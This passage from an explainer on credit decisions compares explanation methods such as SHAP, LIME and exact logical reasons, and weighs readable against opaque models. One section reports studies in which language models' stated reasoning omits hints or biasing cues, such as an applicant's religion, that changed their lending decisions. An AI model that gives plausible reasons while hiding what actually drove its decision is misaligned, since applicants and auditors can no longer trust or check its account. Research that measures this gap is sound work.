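They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight public datasets, including one about credit approval. For 20 examples at a time, they varied each input by up to 10 per cent of its range and compared the change in the model's output with what the shares would lead a reader to expect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and other methods that examine only inputs similar to the one being explained did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no better than guessing on images.

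The networks for tabular data were small, and the experiment did not include tree ensembles, whose outputs move in steps and so aren't covered by the theorem as stated. A lender with a tree ensemble can't assume that its results would be as bad, but it can't assume they would be better either, because a step up and a step down at 46 per cent can produce the same share as easily as a slope.

### Measures of faithfulness that disagree

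When explanations conflict, scoring each one for faithfulness may not identify the best one. Researchers have proposed many such scores, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* shows that they can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

Two of the scores, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, are based on the few facts that an explanation ranks highest. Sufficiency measures how much of the model's score remains when the tester keeps those facts and replaces or removes the rest. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's score falls when the tester replaces or removes those facts and keeps the rest.

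Suppose a second applicant has high debts and no guarantor. Either is enough for the model to decline the application, but the explanation gives only "high debts". If the tester keeps the debts and adds a guarantor, the model still declines, so the explanation gets a perfect score for sufficiency. If the tester lowers the debts and changes nothing else, the model still declines because there is no guarantor, so the explanation gets zero for comprehensiveness.

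A third score, infidelity, measures how badly the shares predict the changes in the model's output when someone alters the inputs. The paper tests all three scores on an invented model with four inputs, which gives one particular case a score of 20:

| Explanation | Top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Score lost when only the top two remain (lower is better) | Score lost without the top two (higher is better) |
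|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Explanation A scores best on infidelity, B on sufficiency and C on comprehensiveness. The example proves that the scores can conflict, but it does not show how often they do for real credit models.

According to the paper, requiring an explanation to be "faithful", or accurate, is incomplete because a list of facts could mean either that those facts were enough for the decision or that the decision would have been different without them. No test can establish whether the list is true until somebody decides which meaning is intended. A bank buying an explanation tool should therefore ask which score the vendor used and what the vendor put in place of the facts it removed.

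### Proving that a decision was wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues examined whether applicants who think the lender made a mistake could ever prove it with LIME, counterfactuals or a related method called Anchors. An anchor is a set of conditions under which similar applicants nearly always get the same decision, in effect a sufficient reason that allows exceptions. To favor the methods, the researchers assumed that the applicant holds a correct rule of thumb about lending and that the explanation conflicts with it.

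One such rule is that nearly identical applicants should get the same decision. A counterfactual might show that the lender would have approved a refused applicant if their payments had been just 10 lower. If so small a difference shouldn't matter, one of the two decisions must be wrong, but the lender may have been right to refuse and the hypothetical approval may be the mistake. Sometimes a small difference should matter. For example, an 18-year-old applicant can legally borrow, but a 17-year-old can't.

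Another rule is that asking for more money should not make approval more likely. LIME might show that it does for cases similar to this applicant's. The model's estimates must then be wrong for some of those cases, but perhaps only for loan sizes the applicant never requested, and perhaps by too little to change any decision. Most models have some errors. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that all three methods can give an applicant grounds for suspicion but not enough to overturn the refusal. They mention Shapley values only in passing, and rate one counterfactual version even lower because it relies on cases far from the applicant.

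Huang and Grote consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to find errors in the data. A lender that refuses anyone with both heavy debts and a missed payment could truthfully tell an applicant that smaller debts would have changed the result. If the missed payment was recorded by mistake, that explanation gives the applicant no reason to look for the error.

Freiesleben and colleagues suggest better evidence, including the decisions of other models that the same development process could have produced. Suppose the lender trains 100 equally good models, and 30 would approve the applicant while 70 would refuse. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong. Unless the lender has a reason to prefer the model it used, there is at least a 30 per cent chance that its decision on this applicant was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues would also let applicants run corrected data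 through the model to see whether the decision changes. They admit that training extra models is a burden and that opening the model to queries could expose trade secrets.

All of this assumes that the lender is acting in good faith, but developers can also deliberately build models that mislead these explanation methods.

### Testing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to state the baseline. In the guarantor model, the shares depend heavily on who the applicant is compared with:

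| Compared with | Share of debts | Share of guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| The average of all four combinations | +0.375 | -0.125 |
| Someone with low debts and a guarantor (approved) | +1 | 0 |
| Someone with low debts and no guarantor (declined) | +0.5 | -0.5 |

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) counts this as a failure only when a researcher leaves out the baseline or presents the result as the only valid one, since different baselines answer different questions. This standard is fair and would let an auditor repeat the calculation, but it gives less help with choosing the baseline. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and that using zero, the mean or the median can change the result. *Navigating Disagreement* argues that the reference for a refusal should be close to the standard for approval, and in the table, using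 the approved applicant as the reference does give the guarantor a share of zero.

Even with a well-chosen baseline, Shapley values can understate the effect of correcting facts that act together. In another example from *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, a short credit history and high card use together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving each fact 2, so a letter with room for two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the card use would lower the score by the full 4, more than correcting either of the facts in the letter. If the card balance on file was wrong, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

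Another remedy is to test the tool on a model whose logic is known. The guarantor model would quickly expose the fault in LIME with a wide neighbourhood. A lender could go further by using a few written rules to decide several thousand real applications, then checking whether the tool identifies the facts those rules used. Marques-Silva and Huang did a comparable test by calculating exact Shapley values for small models. They report a worrying result: these values had little or no correlation with the estimates from SHAP, which is designed to approximate them.

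Failing such a check is a good reason to reject a tool, but passing is weaker evidence in its favour, because a tool that correctly explains a model with three rules may not correctly explain one with a hundred trees. Nobody can repeat the check on the opaque model itself, because the lender doesn't know the correct answer.

The lender can still test the opaque model on specific questions, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. A single run shows whether payments of 1,600 would lead to approval, but checking whether the model is sensitive to small changes takes more. They consider ten inputs that can each change by up to 5 per cent, and a model whose output never changes faster than its inputs. About 20,000 random runs would have at least a 90 per cent chance of catching a change of more than 1 per cent in the output, with no false alarms. For one input, their formula gives a similar chance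 after five runs. A bank can do 20,000 runs, but the number needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, so the method works best for narrow questions.

Exact logical explanations avoid both sampling and baselines. For the applicant with a guarantor, the only sufficient reason is high debts, which is the right answer. The second applicant has high debts and no guarantor, and each is a sufficient reason for the decision. Marques-Silva and Huang note that a counterfactual, a change that reverses the decision, has to break every sufficient reason for it. This applicant must therefore both reduce the debts and find a guarantor.

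Marques-Silva and Huang acknowledge that the method's computing time is a drawback. As the previous section described, solvers can handle modest tree ensembles but not large networks, and the reasons they find are often too long for a letter. The method also doesn't measure how much an input matters, so an input counts as relevant even if it matters only in combination with facts that almost no applicant has.

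An exact explanation of a model's decision also doesn't show whether the data was correct. Freiesleben and colleagues mention public records that belong to another person with the same name. If a lender refuses an applicant because of that other person's debts, "high debts" is still the exact reason for the refusal, and the lender will find the mistake only by checking where the record came from.

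## Can a language model's own account serve as a record of its reasons?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read a loan application with its bank statements and letters, recommend a decision and write a paragraph of reasons. The lender therefore needs no separate method to get an explanation. According to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026), banks already let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. The model's paragraph is more output from the same network, whereas a rule engine's trace lists the rules the engine applied. A lender could still file the paragraph as the reason trace, because it may read like a credit officer's note.

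### How the model produces its reasons

A language model is a very large neural network that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and the software picks one. Suppose the model has read the file of the applicant with debt payments at 45 per cent of income and has written "decline". If the lender asks why, the model produces its answer in the same way. "The debt payments are too high" is a likely continuation because refusals often come with that reason, and this may be so even if something else in the file was decisive. The network can use its earlier internal values as it writes, but nothing in the procedure ensures that the explanation describes them.

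Reasoning written before the answer, known as a chain of thought, is a better candidate for a record of a model's reasons than an explanation written afterwards. The model reads this reasoning when it produces the answer, so the text can affect the decision. A chain of thought can still be incomplete. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that giving Claude Opus 4.5 meaningless filler text before it answered raised its accuracy from 45.8 to 57.0 per cent on one task and from 71.8 to 81.8 per cent on another. The filler contained no reasoning, so the extra work must have happened inside the network. Not every model benefited, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on one of the tasks.

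Some language models work as agents, taking a series of steps and using tools such as a document search. The surrounding software can log each document the agent opened and each tool it called. Such a log is good evidence of what the agent did, but it doesn't show why the agent opened a tax return rather than payslips, or how it interpreted what it read.

A model's written reasoning may not record why it gave an answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models about contested matters, such as whether a county should resettle refugees. They put the same cue about the user's views either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. When an answer followed the cue, the reasoning was less likely to record a decision to follow it if the cue had come through the tool. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points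 across all 15 models.

If a loan agent opened an email in which a branch manager hoped the application would succeed, the log would list the email, but the agent's reasoning might well omit its influence. The experiment used opinion questions and tool calls that the researchers scripted, so the gap between the log and the reasoning could be larger or smaller for loans.

### The hint test

Researchers usually test stated reasoning by planting an influence and checking whether the model's explanation includes it. They ask a multiple-choice question, note the answer, and then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, for instance that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a complete account would include it.

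In 2023 Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' reasoning mentioned cues that influenced their answers, such as the position of the right answer in worked examples. The cues regularly changed the answers, but the reasoning didn't mention them. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the method to their study. In 2025 Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied the test to models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent.

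Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions, and found 10,276 answers that had switched to the hinted option. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them, ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost double its earlier figure. Young attributes the increase partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A second method of classifying the same answers raised the overall figure to 82.6 per cent, so the exact rates deserve little weight. Both methods found answers from every model where the reasoning omitted the hint.

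A lender that kept only the model's final answers would lose most of the evidence that a hint had played a part. A rough keyword count in the same study found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

Ordering the model to disclose such influences has drawbacks. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested 11 models in December 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their reasoning mentioned the hint in 20.7 per cent of trials, but this figure includes trials in which the hint had no effect, so it isn't comparable with Young's. Instructing the models to report any hints raised the rate to 100 per cent, but they also appeared to report hints in 68.2 per cent of trials that contained none, and their accuracy fell by 15.9 points. Mehta detected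 reports by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice", so some of the apparent reports in trials without hints may have been statements that there was no hint.

The hint test detects only omissions, which is a serious objection to reading these results as proof that the reasoning is false. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites one that did not. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that any short account of a huge computation has to leave things out.

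Zaman and Srivastava ran each prompt 128 times on three small models. With the professor hint, one model had a nearly 90 per cent chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts in which it followed the hint, while the other two stayed below 50 per cent. For hints hidden in the formatting, extra attempts barely raised the chance of a mention. They also replaced the reasoning with three dots in cases where it hadn't mentioned the hint. This changed the answer in up to 60 per cent of cases, depending on the model and hint, so the reasoning had often affected the answer even though it left out the hint.

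This is a good defence of the reasoning as evidence about the model, but it doesn't make the reasoning an adequate record of a refusal. If a fact changed the decision, the applicant and the auditor need to know about it. It doesn't help them that the fact would have appeared in the reasoning in one of fifteen other attempts.

### Loan files and benefit refusals

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for influences on lending decisions that language models left out of their stated reasoning. They had seven models approve or reject 2,500 synthetic loan applications, and made paired versions of the applications that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's religion. They reported an influence as unstated if it shifted approvals by more than chance would explain and the reasoning cited it in at most 30 per cent of the pairs where the decisions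 differed.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the pairs where the decision changed. In one pair, a single sentence about religion changed the decision. The reasoning for the rejection treated the debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable, while the reasoning for the approval treated it as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. Five of the models favoured women, by 1.5 to 2.8 points, and two favoured formally written applications, by 3.3 and 4.4 points.

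Each version of a file went through the model only once, so a single changed decision could be due to chance. But chance should produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other, and the changes over 2,500 pairs were not evenly split. The effects are small and the models date from 2025, so a lender would need to test its own model. The Finnish credit score described earlier at least recorded the points for gender and language, whereas with these models the file would contain only a sensible-looking remark about debt.

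Language models can also explain decisions made by other software. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) gave 20 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, refusals to explain from seven rule systems. Three of these systems covered US food assistance, public housing and student aid. One family had too many assets for public housing and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough for a refusal. Gemma-4-12B, a small Google model, mentioned only the assets. Its explanation was true, but a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would be refused again because it still owned the home.

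Arunkumar V measured how often changing the facts in an explanation could reverse the decision. For refusals with several possible reasons, the rate was 92 to 99 per cent for the five Anthropic and OpenAI models available only as commercial services, and 23 to 70 per cent for the smallest models. With four or more independent reasons, the commercial models' average fell to 84 per cent. Three small models averaged 95 per cent when given the full list of reasons, computed from the rules.

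That last arrangement seems the safest, because the engine's trace remains the record and staff can check the model's wording against it. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes similar proposals for opaque credit models, in which a language model turns feature attributions into prose. Any error in the attributions would carry over into the letter.

### Running the same file twice

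Two applicants with identical files should get the same decision. A scorecard guarantees this, but a language model usually doesn't, because the software picks each token partly at random. If a model declines a borderline application in 90 per cent of runs, two identical applications will get different decisions 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

Some models let the user switch off the randomness, so that the software always picks the most likely token. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, did this with six small models and repeated 1,264 multiple-choice questions unchanged, and every choice stayed the same. But a bank that rents a model may not have this option. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 5 rejects the settings that control randomness.

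A language model can give different reasons for the same decision. In Zaman and Srivastava's repeated runs, the same prompt led to the same hinted answer, but the explanation did not always mention the hint. A lender can measure this variation by running a sample of files many times and counting how often the decision and the main reason change. A repeatable account can still be inaccurate, as can a repeatable SHAP explanation. The lender also needs to keep the original output, the full prompt and the model version, because a rerun may not reproduce what the applicant received.

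### Checking the reasons it gives

If a model's stated reason for rejecting an application is missing proof of income, the lender can test this by adding a payslip and running the file again. Rastogi tried a version of this with quiz questions. The models chose between short profiles of films or people and named a fact missing from one they had rejected. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying that fact to the rejected profile in one run, and an irrelevant sentence of similar length in another.

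When three models chose among four options, cases where only the missing fact made the model choose the edited profile outnumbered cases where only an irrelevant sentence did by 3.57 to 1. The difference was not statistically significant for three other models, or for the original three with six options. The clearest result was that even an irrelevant sentence had more effect in the profile the model had criticised than in one it hadn't mentioned. So a changed decision after the payslip arrives is weak evidence that the payslip was the reason, unless the lender also tries adding an irrelevant document.

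A simpler check is whether the stated fact is true. In about 32 per cent of the specific rejections in Rastogi's study, the profile contained the fact that the model had called missing. The study used small models and quiz material, but a reviewer can catch the same mistake in a loan file by looking for the payslip that the model says is missing.

The best case for using a language model's account is that it can direct a credit officer to evidence they can check. If the account cites a missed payment in the March bank statement, the officer can check the statement, whether or not the missed payment caused the recommendation. The officer can then decide on evidence they have seen and record their own reasons. In a long file this could save hours. But the account directs the officer only to what it mentions, and nobody would have found the effect of religion by checking debt ratios. The lender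 therefore also needs to test the model by changing the files and comparing the decisions, as Arcuschin and colleagues did.

### How much banks expect to delegate

Many bankers expect AI to make decisions without a bank officer. In June and July 2026, FT Longitude, the research arm of the *Financial Times*, surveyed 300 banking executives in 31 countries. The software companies SAS and Microsoft sponsored the survey, and the results came out in October. According to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026), 10 per cent said that AI already made autonomous credit or risk decisions at scale in their banks. A quarter expected this within two years and 76 per cent within five. Sixty-three per cent would consider a less transparent model if it performed better than an explainable one.

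*Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 82 per cent of the executives surveyed said their banks used generative AI, which includes language models, for decision-making, and that 41 per cent reported using agents. The questions about autonomous decisions covered AI in general, including conventional statistical models. Executives' forecasts are weak evidence of what banks will do, and both of the survey's sponsors sell AI products to banks.

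Only 18 per cent said their banks had fully working governance processes for AI models. Gibson also reports that 92 per cent had at least one large language model outside formal governance, though EconoTimes gives that figure for AI models of any kind. A bank without such governance may not be keeping the prompts, model versions and action logs it would need to investigate a disputed refusal.

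## How much accuracy does an explainable model give up?

On ordinary tables of applicant data, the best readable models usually come close to the best opaque ones and sometimes match them. Bankers in the SAS and Microsoft survey who said they would consider trading transparency for performance may therefore have little to gain. Plain logistic regression does fall behind, with an AUC 0.05 to 0.06 lower in two 2026 studies. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random bad case, such as a borrower who later defaults, as riskier than a random good one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

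How much accuracy a bank gives up also depends on what it is replacing. Hand-written rules may be much less accurate than a fitted model that anyone can read. That comparison doesn't show whether an opaque model would beat a readable one on the same table of data, or whether a neural network would do better with photographs or raw transactions, which readable models can't easily use.

### Hand-written rules and fitted models

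Card fraud is a good case for comparing rules with fitted models, because banks soon learn from customer complaints which payments were fraudulent. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, trained an explainable boosting machine, a readable model described below, on European card payments. Their test data contained 71,202 payments, 123 of them fraudulent. The model caught 97 frauds, missed 26 and raised ten false alarms.

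The model flagged about one honest payment in 7,000, and 9 per cent of its 107 alerts were false. Both figures can be called a "false-alarm rate", but the second matters more to investigators, who have to work through the alerts.

Suppose a bank instead used a hand-written rule that flagged large payments made abroad at night. If the rule caught the same 97 frauds but also flagged 1 per cent of honest payments, it would raise 711 false alarms, and 88 per cent of its alerts would be wrong. The share is this high because honest payments outnumber frauds by almost 600 to one. Staff could add conditions to reduce false alarms, but each would probably let some fraud through, and people are bad at weighing dozens of weak signals by hand. The figures for this rule are invented, but a bank can get real ones by running its rules and a fitted model over the same past payments.

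Models with nearly the same AUC can differ in ways that matter to investigators. Liyanage and Thayasivam also tuned their model and gave it starting scores derived from a neural network. Its AUC rose only from 0.983 to 0.985, but it caught 105 frauds with only three false alarms. Because the neural network is opaque, a bank that used this version would have to explain the starting scores too. Even with the original version, a bank could not have told a customer why a card was blocked, because the dataset's inputs are anonymised and nobody reading the model's curves can tell what those inputs measure.

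Money laundering is harder to measure because nobody complains about it. A bank knows which alerts its investigators reported to the authorities, but it rarely finds out whether the investigators were right, and it knows almost nothing about the customers its rules never flagged. A model fitted to those records learns to predict what investigators will report. It may well cut the number of alerts they dismiss, but the bank can't tell how much laundering the model misses unless it also investigates a random sample of customers without alerts.

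A model fitted to data isn't always more accurate than one designed by experts. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) compares COMPAS, a tool used in US courts to predict whether people will be arrested again, with three rules that a computer fitted to records from Florida. Experts designed COMPAS without a standard learning algorithm, and it needs more than 130 items of information. The fitted rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. They are far simpler than COMPAS and had similar error rates. A lender couldn't copy them exactly, since one depends on sex.

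A computer can also search for a single rule. Hong and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Pattern Detection Tree for Symbolic Rule-Based Classification*, score a rule by counting the cases it covers and subtracting a penalty for each mistake. With a penalty of 3, a rule that flags 100 payments, 20 of them legitimate, scores 40. A narrower rule that flags 50, two of them legitimate, scores higher, at 44. They suggest that one precise rule is enough for problems such as credit fraud, where they assume the bad cases share one underlying cause. That assumption seems plausible for a batch of stolen card numbers, but less so for fraud in general.

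### Rudin's case against opaque models

Rudin argues that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision when a readable one performs as well, and that a readable one usually does. On well-prepared tables of meaningful inputs, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. Many people assume without evidence that explainability reduces accuracy. A 2016 chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, showed accuracy falling as explainability rose, but Rudin points out that the chart was not based on data.

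Readability can improve accuracy, because people who understand a model can find mistakes in its data. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, where algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on any fixed version of the data. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models were simple.

Complicated models also leave more room for mistakes in daily use. If each of the 130 items in COMPAS has an independent 1 per cent chance of a typing error, about 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one. A test on clean data would not measure the resulting loss of accuracy.

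Rudin suggests two rules for regulators. The stricter one would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally good readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the firm must prove that no readable model of similar accuracy exists, and predicts that opaque models would then rarely qualify. The weaker rule would only require firms to report how accurate readable methods were on the same task. It seems easier to enforce, because a firm can show that its staff failed to find a good readable model but can hardly prove that none exists.

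The best-known example from lending is a 2018 challenge set by FICO, the company behind the most widely used US credit scores. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) calls it the first public challenge in explainable machine learning. Entrants were supposed to build an opaque model that predicted default and then explain it. Chen, Lin and colleagues instead submitted a readable additive model, which adds up separate contributions to reach its prediction. Their entry, described in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), won FICO's recognition award. According to Rudin, readable and opaque models performed equally well on FICO's data.

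Rudin was on the team, and the result concerns one dataset. It shows the organisers were wrong to assume entrants needed an opaque model, but it doesn't show how often other lenders could do without one.

### The best evidence on the other side

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets of 1,000 to 532,428 rows. The best was TabPFN-3, a neural network that its developers had already trained on a huge number of synthetic tables. A lender gives it data on past borrowers, their outcomes and the new applicants, and it predicts who will default without further training.

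The mean AUC was 0.764 for TabPFN-3, 0.750 for CatBoost (a popular program for building tree ensembles) and 0.715 for logistic regression. TabPFN-3 beat logistic regression on all 14 datasets. Given 100 pairs of one defaulter and one good borrower, it would rank about five more pairs correctly than logistic regression would. This is strong evidence that the choice of method matters for tabular data.

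How much accuracy logistic regression gives up depends on the amount of data. When Baesens and colleagues cut nine of the larger datasets down to 750 borrowers each, CatBoost scored only slightly higher than logistic regression (0.677 to 0.673), while TabPFN-3 scored 0.700. In another test on six datasets, they removed defaulters until only one borrower in 400 had defaulted. Logistic regression then scored 0.689, CatBoost 0.683 and TabPFN-3 0.718. A bank with few past defaults might therefore gain accuracy from a pretrained model but not from a tree ensemble.

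A model can rank applicants well by risk and still give inaccurate probabilities. TabPFN-3 underestimated the default rate on every dataset, by 1.42 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was off by only 0.08 points. This matters little to a lender that only wants to approve the safest applicants, but one that uses the probabilities to set interest rates or reserves would have to correct them first.

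TabPFN-3 is also harder to explain than a tree ensemble. Each prediction depends on the past borrowers in the lender's table and on patterns the network learned from synthetic data. Baesens and colleagues ask whether feature attributions would stay the same if the lender changed the table.

The weakness in this case against Rudin is that logistic regression was the only readable model tested that lenders commonly use. The researchers left its numerical inputs continuous instead of dividing them into bands, as a scorecard does, so the score could only rise steadily or fall steadily as an input increased. On datasets with more than 99 inputs, they replaced the inputs with at most 99 combinations of them, which made even the logistic regression hard to read. They did not test an explainable boosting machine.

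### Explainable boosting machines

An explainable boosting machine, or EBM, adds up one curve for each input and a few terms that each depend on two inputs. For a loan, the formula is

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j),$$

where $p$ is the probability of default, $\beta_0$ is a starting value, $f_i$ is the curve for input $x_i$, and $f_{ij}$ is the extra effect of two inputs together. Statisticians have used sums of curves since the 1980s. Microsoft Research developed the EBM, which fits them in a newer way.

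The software fits a very small decision tree to the model's remaining errors using only debt, then another using only credit history, and so on through the inputs, repeating the cycle many times. Because each tree uses a single input, the software can add up all the trees for debt to get one curve. It also looks for pairs of inputs that matter in combination. Finally, it repeats the process on different samples of the data and averages the results.

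With invented numbers, the applicant whose debt payments are 45 per cent of income might get this result:

| Part of the model | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Starting value | -2.2 |
| Debt payments at 45% of income | +0.8 |
| Credit history of 18 months | +0.5 |
| These two facts together | +0.2 |
| Total | -0.7 |

A total of -0.7 converts to a 33 per cent chance of default. The table is the model's actual calculation, so the lender needs no after-the-fact explanation. Unlike a scorecard, the EBM can treat heavy debts as worse for somebody with a short history. But the pair term makes the refusal letter slightly harder to write, because the 0.2 can't be attributed to either fact alone. The lender still has to choose a baseline before it can say which contributions were the main reasons.

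EBMs do well in published tests. Liyanage and Thayasivam cite figures from the documentation of InterpretML, the software package that contains the EBM. In predicting who earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, logistic regression scored 0.907, the EBM 0.928 and XGBoost, another tree ensemble program, 0.927, so the EBM's curves and pair terms closed the whole gap between logistic regression and XGBoost. On card fraud, the EBM and XGBoost both scored 0.981. On a small heart disease dataset, the EBM scored 0.898 and XGBoost 0.851. Results in a package's own documentation may be selective, but other researchers have found something similar. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), the EBM had a better average rank than XGBoost on a collection of datasets where the task was to predict a number.

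*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested a related additive model on a large collection of tables. The model ranked in the top third when compared with 32 other methods for predicting categories and 29 for predicting numbers. The paper also found that the additive structure helped when the test data differed systematically from the training data. This could matter to lenders, who fit models to borrowers from one economic period and use them in the next.

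*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose performance when the outcome depends on many inputs in combination, though they remain competitive on tabular data, especially small tables. For example, if a short history, high card use and a recent move raised risk only when all three occurred together, an EBM limited to pairwise interactions could only approximate the effect.

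People can also see every curve in a model and still not understand it. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, complains that the two-input terms in EBMs are often so irregular, with sharp local jumps, that nobody can check them against what they know about the subject. Suppose the risk curve for debt rises, dips at 37 per cent of income and rises again. A credit officer can read the dip exactly but may have no idea whether it is real. Koike restricts each two-input term to a simple bump and reports accuracy comparable to that of standard additive models on six datasets. The restricted model also comes close to the accuracy of additive models with unrestricted two-input terms, which suggests that much of the irregularity contributes little to accuracy.

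Readable models can also benefit from pretraining. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a pretrained network that produces all the curves of an additive model in one pass. The network is opaque, but a lender could inspect the curves before using them.

### Making risk move one way

Developers can add a monotonic constraint, which lets a model's estimated risk move in only one direction as an input rises. With this constraint on debt payments, a higher payment can raise the estimated risk or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it if the other inputs stay the same. In a tree ensemble, for example, the software can reject any split that would give applicants with more debt a lower risk. The two-input network described earlier would violate this constraint, because more debt made people with six years of credit history look safer.

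The constraint guarantees that paying off debt will never make the applicant's score worse. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that a feature attribution can't guarantee this. A large ensemble is still not readable with the constraint, and Rudin describes such models as lightly constrained, at the opposite end of a spectrum from fully transparent ones.

If every input has a fixed direction, sufficient reasons are also as easy to check as on a scorecard. Each input then has a most favourable value that doesn't depend on the others, so the check takes only one run of the model.

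The loss of accuracy depends on whether the constraint's direction is right. If more debt does mean more risk, the constraint mostly prevents the model from learning chance patterns in the data, and it may improve accuracy when there are few past cases. The direction is harder to choose for the number of credit cards, because people with no cards may be riskier than people with two, and so may people with ten. A constraint that made risk rise with every card would miss the higher risk of people with no cards. Some inputs, such as occupation, have no natural order to constrain.

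### Why studies give different answers

Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, found one of the larger gaps, using 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. The July study reports an AUC of 0.734 for logistic regression and 0.792 for a neural network. Set beside the earlier results, it looks like this:

| Study | Data | Readable model | Opaque model | Opaque model's lead |
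|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcarva | 20,000 loan applications | Logistic regression, 0.734 | Neural network, 0.792 | 0.06 |
| Baesens and colleagues | 14 loan datasets, 1,000 to 532,428 rows | Logistic regression, 0.715 | TabPFN-3, 0.764 | 0.05 |
| Liyanage and Thayasivam | Personal income | EBM, 0.928 | XGBoost, 0.927 | None |
| Liyanage and Thayasivam | Card fraud | EBM, 0.981 | XGBoost, 0.981 | None |

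The choice of readable model probably explains much of the difference. Both studies with large gaps used logistic regression, and the gap disappears in the rows with an EBM. But those rows aren't about loans, so they don't prove that an EBM would have closed the gap in the other two studies. None of these studies compares an EBM with an opaque model on lending data, the comparison a lender most needs, so a lender would have to run that test on its own records.

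The accuracy gap also depends on how the data is prepared. A developer who gives logistic regression an input such as "missed payments in the past year" has supplied a pattern that an opaque model might have found in the raw columns, so the opaque model may have less of an advantage. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites several studies in which tree ensembles were among the best performers on credit data, but a ranking of methods on one version of the data doesn't show how much the simpler methods would have gained from better preparation.

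On small datasets, chance can change how models rank. In *It's 2025*, Baker (2025) tested readable models on 1,000 German credit cases. Always predicting the more common outcome was right 69.1 per cent of the time. The EBM was right 68.1 per cent of the time and logistic regression 64.3, so both did worse than a method that ignores the applicant. If 200 cases were set aside for testing, chance alone would typically move each result by about three percentage points, so a one-point difference on such a dataset means very little.

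A model with a higher AUC can also treat groups less equally. In Alcarva's study, the disparate-impact ratio, which is a marginalised group's rate of favourable decisions divided by that of other applicants, was 0.67 for logistic regression and 0.58 for the neural network. A ratio of 1 would mean equal rates. A model trained to reduce the disparity had a ratio of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765. A lender that used this model would keep only about half of the neural network's AUC lead over the original logistic regression.

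### Text, images and raw transactions

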